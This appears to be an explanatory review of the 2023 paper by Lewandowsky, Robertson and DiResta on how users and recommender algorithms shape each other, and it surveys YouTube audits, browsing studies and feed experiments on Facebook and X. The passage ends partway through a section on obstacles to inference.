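# Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta on how users and recommender algorithms shape each other

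## The 2023 paper and what it means by entanglement

A recommender algorithm is software that selects and orders the content a user sees, largely from records of past behaviour. It fills the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and X, suggests the next video on YouTube and ranks books on Amazon. What users watch or skip helps determine what they are shown next, which in turn limits what they can then watch or skip. This makes it hard to know whether these systems push people towards extreme politics, false news or harmful material, because the recorded behaviour is already partly a product of the system being studied.

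In July 2023, Stephan Lewandowsky, Ronald E. Robertson and Renee DiResta addressed this difficulty in *Challenges in Understanding Human-Algorithm Entanglement During Online Information Consumption*, published in Perspectives on Psychological Science. They use "entanglement" to mean that users' actions change what an algorithm shows them, which in turn changes their later actions. They argue that researchers outside the platforms lack the data to study this interaction properly. This account relies on the paper's abstract and on published descriptions of the paper, chiefly Eastwood's *The Need to Look Deeper and Investigate Big Tech Algorithms*, a review for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

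Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist, studies the persistence of misinformation and how platform algorithms may contribute to its spread, according to the University of Bristol. The University of Potsdam says that a report on technology and democracy, with Lewandowsky as first author, helped shape EU digital legislation. Robertson measures what people do on platforms and how far algorithms personalise what they see, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), a work on studying such systems from the outside. DiResta managed technical research at the Stanford Internet Observatory from 2019 to 2024, where she examined state influence campaigns and other online abuse. Her current work at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy includes ways to give users more control over what they see.

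The journal later included the article in a 15-article special issue on "Algorithms in Our Lives", *Volume 19, Issue 5* (2024). In its notice of the collection, *Interplay Between Humans and Algorithms the Focus of Journal Special Collection*, the Association for Psychological Science says the articles aim to show how algorithms influence people's lives and how research can improve the design of algorithms.

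### How a recommender algorithm learns from behaviour

TikTok has published an outline of how it builds its For You feed, the stream of videos on the app's home screen. The system first retrieves many videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip it, and combines these estimates into a single score. It sorts the videos by score, replaces some that resemble their neighbours too closely, and applies further rules, such as excluding videos by creators under 16. The estimates draw on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. If two people have both engaged with the same two videos, one person's interest in a third video can raise its score for the other.

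X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts in a similar way. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the feed code X released in January 2026 uses a machine-learning model to predict engagement from a user's history of likes, replies and shares, then orders posts by that prediction.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its next input. Users' choices make up the data on which a recommender trains, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. Small differences can grow or shrink as the loop repeats. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) treats this loop as a feature of every recommender built on machine learning. People have always adapted to their tools and adapted the tools in turn, but this happens much faster with recommenders because platforms can retrain them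 with little or no human oversight.

### From implicit to explicit demand

Lewandowsky and colleagues place the coupling on a continuum from implicit to explicit demand. Explicit demand is a user's deliberate request for content, and Eastwood reports the example of subscribing to a YouTube channel. Implicit demand is inferred by an algorithm from behaviour without any request, as on TikTok's For You page. Eastwood also gives two other examples of implicit demand, which are choosing a Netflix programme from suggestions based on earlier viewing and ratings, and choosing a book on Amazon from a ranking based on earlier purchases. These two cases help to explain why the paper uses a continuum rather than two separate categories, since someone who deliberately gives a thriller a high rating has not asked to be shown more thrillers.

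In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) later ran their own test accounts on TikTok. One account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200, against 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%. The cooking and betting accounts both began with a search, which is an explicit request, so the figures combine the effects of searching and watching.

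The same team then tested how a user might withdraw an interest. Among accounts with identical cooking histories, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for those that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". Marking videos "Not interested" usually had a stronger effect than skipping them, but skipping worked about as well in five of fifteen longer runs across three topics. Neither signal had a permanent effect. When accounts that had been skipping cooking videos started watching them again, the topic returned in all five runs.

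Users also learn to use the implicit end of the continuum deliberately. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people who use platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees described clicking on posts to get more like them, and skipping quickly past posts they disliked so that the system would register it. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. It makes demand harder to infer, because a skip from boredom and a skip meant as an instruction can look the same in the platform's records.

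*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) uses "entanglement" to describe the experience of users who cannot clearly connect their actions with the feed's responses. Lewandowsky and colleagues use the word more broadly, so that even a user who understands the feed perfectly and steers it skillfully is still part of the loop.

### Effects on the feed and effects on the network

A click can alter a feed within minutes, but Lewandowsky and colleagues stress that interactions with algorithms can also have longer-term effects because they modify the underlying social network. For example, if a user follows an account that the platform recommends, that account's posts will keep arriving even if the user switches to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Turning the algorithm off would leave that part of its influence in place. Researchers have since tested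 this possibility by tracking which accounts people follow after a change of feed.

Recommendations may also affect the shape of whole networks. In *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, an article in the same special issue, Metzler and Garcia (2023) note that recommendations may have made triangles more common. A triangle is a group of three people who all have ties to one another. Researchers who follow individuals for a few weeks would probably miss such a change.

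### Why a snapshot cannot separate taste from amplification

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. A user clicks on 50% of the items shown about topic A and 40% of those about topic B. The first round shows 50 items on each topic, and each later round shows the topics in proportion to their clicks in the round before. In the first round, the user clicks on 25 items about A and 20 about B, so the odds of A among the clicks are 25 to 20, or 1.25. The second round shows the topics in that ratio, and the user's unchanged click rates multiply the odds by 1.25 again. After *n* rounds, the odds are 1.25 to the power *n*.

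| Round | Share of A in the feed | Odds of A among clicks | Share of A among clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 1.56 | 61% |
| 5 | 71% | 3.05 | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 9.31 | 90% |

Suppose a second user sees an evenly split feed throughout and is 9.3 times as likely to click on an item about A as on one about B. About 90% of this user's clicks are also on items about A. A researcher who sees only the clicks from round ten cannot tell whether a user has a strong preference or a mild one that the feed has amplified.

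Records of what each user saw would distinguish the two cases. In round ten, 88% of the first feed was about A, compared with 50% of the second, so dividing clicks by items shown recovers the preferences of 1.25 and 9.3. This works because tastes in the example never change. If seeing more of A also made the user like A more, the ratio would change over time, and exposure records from one moment would no longer be enough to work out the user's original taste.

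The result also depends on how closely the feed follows the clicks. If half of every feed stayed evenly split and only the other half copied the last round, A would level off at about 61% of clicks. Real platforms have some features that limit repetition, such as TikTok's check for similar videos, but outsiders cannot easily tell how strong they are. The example shows that a loop can turn a small preference into a large imbalance, but whether a given platform does so would have to be measured.

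Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) studied the problem in simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 artificial users fixed tastes and compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained after every round on the behaviour they had already influenced. More rounds of retraining made users' behaviour more alike, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Because tastes were fixed, the convergence came entirely from which items users saw and in what order. A simulation of this kind cannot establish how large any such effect is on a real platform.

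*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) describes a stricter version of the problem, under the name "preference entanglement". Two models of a recommender's users may make different assumptions about preferences and still predict exactly the same pattern of interactions, so no amount of interaction data could distinguish them. The proof concerns one family of statistical models, and the ambiguity disappears under added assumptions about how preferences work, so the result gives no reason to think that taste and amplification are always inseparable.

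Robertson had already shown one way to get the missing information. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The extension saved the search results volunteers saw, and the team compared these with the links they followed and the sites they visited. Each news source had a partisanship score between −1 and 1. In 2018 the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.062 in the results Google showed them, 0.106 in the results they followed and 0.206 in their browsing overall. The order was the same in 2020. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' choices drove engagement with partisan news more than Google's curation did.

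That is good evidence about search, where results respond to a query the user typed. It applies less well to a feed that infers what people want. The figure for overall browsing also includes visits that may have started from a recommendation on another platform, so it doesn't measure users' preferences alone.

### Metzler and Garcia on existing social causes

Metzler and Garcia accept that people and algorithms form a feedback loop, but they read the evidence as showing that algorithms mostly reinforce existing social forces, above all the desires for connection and status. They warn that blaming the technology can distract from causes such as economic insecurity and populist politics.

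Metzler and Garcia draw some of their evidence from Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, when recommender algorithms played no role on the site. A study of that period found that Facebook's arrival had a moderate effect on depression and a small one on anxiety disorders, with signs that unhealthy comparison with other people was responsible. A study of Facebook data from 2014 found that users' social networks determined what appeared in their feeds much more than the algorithm did. Metzler and Garcia also cite a finding that only one in 100,000 YouTube users who started with moderate content later moved to the far right. Lewandowsky and colleagues, by contrast, drew on a review of 23 YouTube studies, most of which implicated the recommender in users' access to problematic content.

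Metzler and Garcia's history of Facebook shows how hard it is to assign responsibility within a loop, where the company and the people using its site keep adapting to each other. Facebook's early algorithm optimised for clicks, likes, comments and time on the site, and publishers responded with clickbait. In 2015 the company began to favour the time people spent reading or watching, after which users became more passive and shared less of their own material. It then tried to encourage "meaningful social interactions" by promoting posts from friends and posts with many comments, but the posts with the most comments also made people angriest. In 2018 Facebook gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like, but by 2020 it had cut that weight to zero.

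The two articles are closer than their emphases suggest. In the worked example, the algorithm only reinforces an existing preference, yet it raises the odds from 1.25 to more than nine, so an algorithm can be "mostly reinforcing" and still have a large effect. Entanglement also weakens the inference from the 2014 Facebook data. If earlier recommendations helped determine who was connected to whom, some of the apparent influence of the social network is the indirect influence of an algorithm, though those data don't show how much.

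Much of the evidence behind Metzler and Garcia's conclusion comes from platforms where posts travel mainly through social ties. They cautioned that Facebook and Instagram had begun to copy TikTok's recommendation-based video feeds, and that this trend "may entirely change our current conclusions". The trend moves users towards the implicit end of Lewandowsky and colleagues' continuum, where the platform has the most control over what appears.

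### The paper's three requests

Lewandowsky and colleagues ask for greater transparency, more data sharing and stronger protection for external researchers who examine algorithms. According to Eastwood, they complain that much of what investigators know comes from whistleblowers, and they support the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to give approved researchers access to user data.

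Transparency would let outsiders see what a feed optimises for and how it weighs a like against a skip. But Metzler and Garcia point out that when Twitter released its algorithm in 2023, evaluating its effects still required information about the trained models that make suggestions to individual users. Shared data could provide the record missing from the worked example, showing both what people saw and what they chose over a long enough period to catch changes in the network. Metzler and Garcia also found that data for large studies over time were unavailable, and thought that the EU's Digital Services Act might help. The request for protection matters most to researchers who work without a platform's cooperation, as Robertson and colleagues did with their browser extension and Kaplan and colleagues did with their test accounts.

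## What records of users and tests of recommendations show

Outside researchers lack the platforms' internal data, so they have studied recommendations mainly through automated tests and browsing records. Most of the work described here is about whether YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremist videos.

In an automated test, software opens YouTube, plays a chosen video and follows the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one, so personal taste cannot explain which videos it reaches. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), researchers ran more than 12,000 such sessions on YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each session began with no viewing history, and autoplay chose the next four videos. A test like this shows what YouTube recommends to someone with no viewing history, but not what it recommends to someone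 with years of it, or whether real people would watch what it recommends.

In browsing studies, people agree to let software record the pages they visit, often over months or years. These records show what people chose, but a plain list of visited pages leaves out the recommendations they saw and ignored. It also cannot show what they would have watched without recommendations.

### The 2022 review of YouTube studies

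Lewandowsky and colleagues drew on a review of studies that were mostly automated tests. For that review, *Systematic review* (2022), Yesilada and Lewandowsky screened 1,187 studies and kept 23, dated between 2013 and 2021. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading users to problematic content, seven (almost a third) had mixed results, and two did not implicate it.

The count also depends on what the reviewers meant by leading users to such content. Their definition covers two different problems, recommendations from a harmless channel to a harmful video and recommendations from one harmful video to another. One of the reviewed studies, on videos unsafe for children, found that moves from safe to unsafe videos were rare while moves between unsafe videos were common. The review also covered vaccines, pseudoscience and climate change as well as political extremism, and it treated all the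 studies as equal in quality.

Only four of the 23 studies accounted for personalisation by building up search and watch histories before collecting recommendations. Yesilada and Lewandowsky warn that researchers have so little access to YouTube's system that their models may not match how it works. Many of the studies are also old, describing the system before or soon after the changes YouTube announced in 2019 to reduce recommendations of what it calls borderline content.

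### Automated tests with a viewing history

Later tests dealt with part of the personalisation problem. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated viewers, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions. The programs then collected homepage recommendations and followed the "up next" video for up to 20 steps.

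The homepage recommendations closely reflected the training. A program trained on very right-wing videos had a 65.5% chance of being shown another one as its first recommendation, and the equivalent chance for programs trained on very left-wing videos was 58%. Following the trail barely changed how extreme the videos were. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average score for very right-wing videos on the right-wing trails rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

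Channels on existing lists of problematic content made up at most 2.5% of recommendations at any step, but 36.1% of the programs encountered at least one. Even a low rate reached many programs because each collected about 80 recommendations on average. The 36.1% is not a rate of exposure to extremism, because the lists included channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as QAnon and white-identity channels. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their programs accepted every recommendation and that they had no data on what real users would click.

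### Chen and colleagues' record of what people saw and chose

Robertson helped collect that missing information for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the pages they visited and saved copies of the YouTube pages they saw, including the recommendations. The team distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones, which can lead viewers to more extreme material.

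Over the study period, 15.4% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is equivalent to about seven people in this sample, and the margin of error runs up to 4.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain, although viewing was clearly concentrated.

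Prior attitudes predicted who these viewers were. Many participants had answered questions about hostile sexism and racial resentment in a 2018 survey. The team's statistical model predicted that someone with the lowest sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone with the highest score for 383 minutes, though the second estimate was very uncertain. On its own, racial resentment also predicted viewing, but it no longer did after the model accounted for hostile sexism.

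Subscribers to the channel that posted the video accounted for 54.7% of views of extremist videos, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7%. Links from outside YouTube led to 46.6% of views of extremist videos and 41.7% of views of videos from mainstream news channels, so outside links are a common route to YouTube videos in general. Extremist videos differed more in which sites their viewers came from, with 9.3% of their views following a visit to an alternative social media site such as Gab or 4chan.

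Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", meaning cases in which a recommendation took someone to more extreme content than they had asked for. They applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
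| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. The team calls its estimates a lower bound, partly because the extension did not record viewing on phones. It also notes that a low rate can still affect many people on a platform as large as YouTube.

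Recommendations helped keep people watching extremist videos. When someone was watching one, 41.1% of the recommendations beside it were other extremist videos. Nyhan, quoted in Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), objected that YouTube was still "hosting [extremist content] for free and funneling it to subscribers".

This helps to explain why work from the same project is cited on both sides. The 2022 review counted an earlier report from the project among the 14 studies that implicated the recommender, while the 2023 article is now a standard citation against the rabbit-hole theory. The earlier report, published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, called exposure to extremist channels "disturbingly common". Recommending more extremist videos to someone already watching one meets the review's definition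 but not the four conditions in the table.

### The case that demand comes first

The largest browsing study, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), provides strong evidence for the role of users' own preferences. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They reasoned that if the recommender were driving people to far-right videos, three signs should appear. People would watch more of this material on YouTube than their other browsing would suggest, they would usually arrive from another YouTube video, and far-right videos would become more common as a viewing session went on.

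The evidence went against all three. People whose YouTube news came mostly from far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. Of all views of far-right videos, 36% came immediately after another YouTube video and 41% after an outside link. Far-right videos did not become more common towards the end of sessions or in longer sessions, and 80% of sessions consisted of a single video.

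The referral figures may understate the recommender's role. A further 8% of views of far-right videos came from the YouTube homepage, which also carries recommendations, so the recommender could have prompted up to 44% of all views of these videos. The session test would also miss an influence that built up over months. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not see recommendations that people ignored. They say they cannot rule out the recommender as a cause, but conclude that their evidence fits better with users preferring the content.

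Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, extend the argument to other platforms. They review evidence that 1% of Twitter users received 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 American election, and that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. When the far-right platform Parler went offline in January 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. If algorithms were the main cause, exposure should be more widespread, and removing one platform should reduce it. Budak and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates the role of algorithms and neglects the role of motivated audiences.

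Their review is not fully independent of the YouTube studies, since its authors include Nyhan, who co-wrote the work with Chen, and David Rothschild and Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the 2021 browsing study. But the two YouTube teams used different samples and tracking methods, and both found a small, committed audience that often arrived from elsewhere. This agreement is good evidence about how people reached extremist videos during the periods studied.

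### Whether a subscription shows independent demand

A subscription is an explicit request, but it may have begun with a recommendation. If a viewer followed one suggestion to an extremist channel, liked it and subscribed, Chen and colleagues would count one rabbit hole under the four conditions in the table, and would count every later view as a subscriber's choice. If the viewer had subscribed before July 2020, the researchers would have counted no rabbit hole. They identified subscriptions by checking the subscribe button on the pages participants viewed, which shows whether someone was subscribed but not what led them to subscribe.

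They acknowledge that recommendations before the 2019 changes may have introduced some participants to extremist channels, and may even have increased their resentment before the 2018 survey measured it. People likely to follow such recommendations might already have subscribed, leaving fewer new cases to find in 2020. Budak and colleagues, citing Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta, similarly accept that feedback loops limit researchers' ability to separate audience demand from the effects of algorithms.

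The same doubt applies to the match between what people watch on YouTube and what they browse elsewhere. Someone who discovers a far-right commentator on YouTube may later start visiting far-right websites. But browsing elsewhere could also affect what people watch on YouTube without any deliberate choice on their part, if trackers on other websites inform YouTube's recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) sets out a test in which automated browsers open news articles on other sites, then return to the YouTube homepage to check for changes.

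None of this proves that past recommendations created today's demand, and the 2021 study gives a reason to doubt that they did so on a large scale. It covers the years before YouTube's changes, when the recommender was supposedly at its worst, yet the share of users in the far-right group fell slightly after a peak at the end of 2016. Mass recruitment should have made the group grow, unless similar numbers were leaving. Over the same period, far-right videos rose from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time. A small audience was watching more, which could have happened because a loop amplified existing tastes, as in the worked example, or because those tastes strengthened for other reasons.

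### Combining real histories with controlled clicks

Two newer studies combine the designs. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) started with 125 viewing histories from real people, deliberately over-representing heavy far-right viewers. Four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from recommendations.

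The accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Subscribing these viewers' test accounts to the three channels they visited most made little difference. In another test, when accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan lean within about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

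This is strong evidence that letting YouTube make every choice in early 2023 would not have made these people's viewing more extreme. It does not show what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything to them. The real histories came from people who had always used YouTube with its recommendations, so the "user preference" in the comparison may include the recommender's earlier influence. Although the recommender stops reflecting an interest after 30 videos, the person may still have it.

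Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, studied real people using their own YouTube accounts. In autumn 2020 they gave 1,639 Americans a random starting video and assigned them either to click whichever recommendation interested them most or to follow a fixed rule. When participants chose freely, Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than others did. Under the fixed rules this difference disappeared, even though YouTube still had each person's history. The video someone was watching strongly predicted what YouTube recommended next, which fits the finding from automated accounts that past viewing quickly lost its influence on the recommendations beside each video.

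Brown and colleagues found that recommendations narrowed over time and drifted towards moderately conservative videos, whatever the viewer's politics. They found no path to increasingly extreme content. The study covered one session per person, so it cannot show what happens over months of use, and its sample did not represent the population. Its data are also six years old, despite the 2026 publication date.

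### Creators as part of the loop

YouTube's creators also respond to audiences, but most of these studies leave creators out. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) asked 1,100 Americans in August 2021, and again a year later, how willing they were to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They had enough YouTube history to compare 52 people who became markedly more extreme with 286 whose views stayed about the same.

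The group that became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Channels especially popular with this group used 39.8% more angry language than other channels, although they included CNN, Fox and MSNBC as well as partisan commentators. But the group's exposure to angry language fell during the year, while it rose among people whose views did not change. This makes it hard to argue that increasing exposure to angry language changed the group's views.

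Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what channels produced helped to predict what people watched a few days later, and the reverse. In the group that became more extreme, changes in the anger of videos produced helped to predict changes in the anger of videos watched three days later, and vice versa. A loop between creators and audiences would produce this pattern, but so could major news events, and anger peaked around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The researchers also reported whichever time lag gave the strongest statistical result, which makes chance findings more likely. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and they had no record of what YouTube recommended. If creators do adjust to their audiences, a recommender could affect what people watch by changing which videos get made, and a test that only follows recommendations among existing videos would miss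 that effect.

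## What experiments with feeds show

A randomised experiment assigns people to feeds by chance. The groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the feed. This comes closer to showing what the same people would have thought if they had used a different feed, which browsing records cannot show. People still enter the experiment with past exposure to recommendations, although that exposure is balanced across the groups on average.

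### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, they report that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil language. But the team detected no change in the users' political attitudes or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other.

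The same collaboration between academics and Meta got a similar result when it removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), these users saw far less political news and clicked on less of it, but their attitudes did not change.

Both experiments took something away from people who already used an algorithmic feed. Neither tested what happens when people start using one.

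### Turning the algorithm on and off on X

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed, the default, and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test the effects of switching feeds in either direction, without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared those assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay.

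The table gives the differences in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | 95% interval | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
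| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |

Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. About three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the other, so a small sample does not explain this result. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, turning the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while turning it off moved opinion by only 0.02.

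People who switched to the algorithm ended up with views close to those of its established users. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33.4% lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm and 41.0% of those who had used the algorithm before and kept it. On the Trump investigations, the figures were 19.6%, 25.2% and 23.4%. This pattern is consistent with the algorithm affecting opinions within weeks and the effect lasting. But the established users differed in other ways, such as being less likely to have a college education, so the comparison is only suggestive.

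### How the algorithm changed the chronological feed

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feeds and 26.7% of the chronological ones. Posts from political activists made up a larger share of the algorithmic feeds than of the chronological ones.

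Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta argued that algorithms can have lasting effects by changing the underlying social network, and Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this. They compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithmic feed with those of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher among those who had switched. The groups had shown no such difference before the experiment, which suggests that it came from the accounts they had followed since then.

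The size of this effect is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, and only 599 participants across all groups ran the extension at the end. The figures on following come only from participants who shared their account names. Among those who started on the chronological feed, the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people.

There is also evidence that following new accounts can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave young American adults incentives to start following progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 election campaign. The participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. Because researchers encouraged them to follow the creators, the experiment tested the effect of following an account rather than of a recommendation.

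### Limits of the X experiment

The experiment randomly selected who had to switch feeds, but participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Using the chronological feed required an active choice, and people who make that choice may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, race and education, and found that the effects of turning the algorithm on and off still differed. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the difference. Some chronological users may also have used the algorithm before turning it off.

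For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports of which feed they used. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check directly among those who ran the extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. People who ignored their assignment would normally make the measured effects smaller, so they are unlikely to have created them.

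Turning the algorithm on or off did not change partisanship or affective polarization. The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The shift towards conservative positions may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting.

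Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting changes in whom people follow help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. That is plausible, but the Meta experiment had no group that switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, so it cannot show whether Facebook's algorithm had already changed users' opinions.

### Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of more politically slanted recommendations. They built a site resembling YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. For their first three experiments, they recruited 7,851 Americans, who saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations shared the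 previous video's political slant on the balanced version of the site, compared with three on the slanted version.

The slanted version changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. It raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, opinions shifted significantly only in the third experiment, by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

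Liu and colleagues point out that their method could detect persuasion. On the slanted site, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. But changing the opening video was a stronger treatment than changing the algorithm, because it replaced at least one whole video. A shift of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is only a quarter to a half of a video per person. If the two versions of the site led people to watch nearly the same videos, their opinions probably wouldn't differ much.

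In a fourth experiment, which used a stronger treatment, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions, although moderates again responded to whether the videos were liberal or conservative. This is good evidence against the idea that a short series of increasingly extreme videos has a strong effect on most viewers. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects on small, susceptible groups or effects that take months or years. Their participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history.

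### Reordering hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much political hostility people saw on X. In the experiment, which Science published in 2025, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. After three days with no changes, for a week the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them near the posts people were reading. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

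Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change equals at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it could not show whether the effects lasted. The sample included only partisans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

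Piccardi and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that switching to X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization. The switch raised the share of conservative posts by about three percentage points, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension cut exposure to flagged posts, normally about a tenth of the feed, by 91%. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the selection of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but they did not test whether X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

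### Four obstacles to inference

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that experiments like these can miss much of a platform's effect on society. They describe four obstacles in a 2026 revision.

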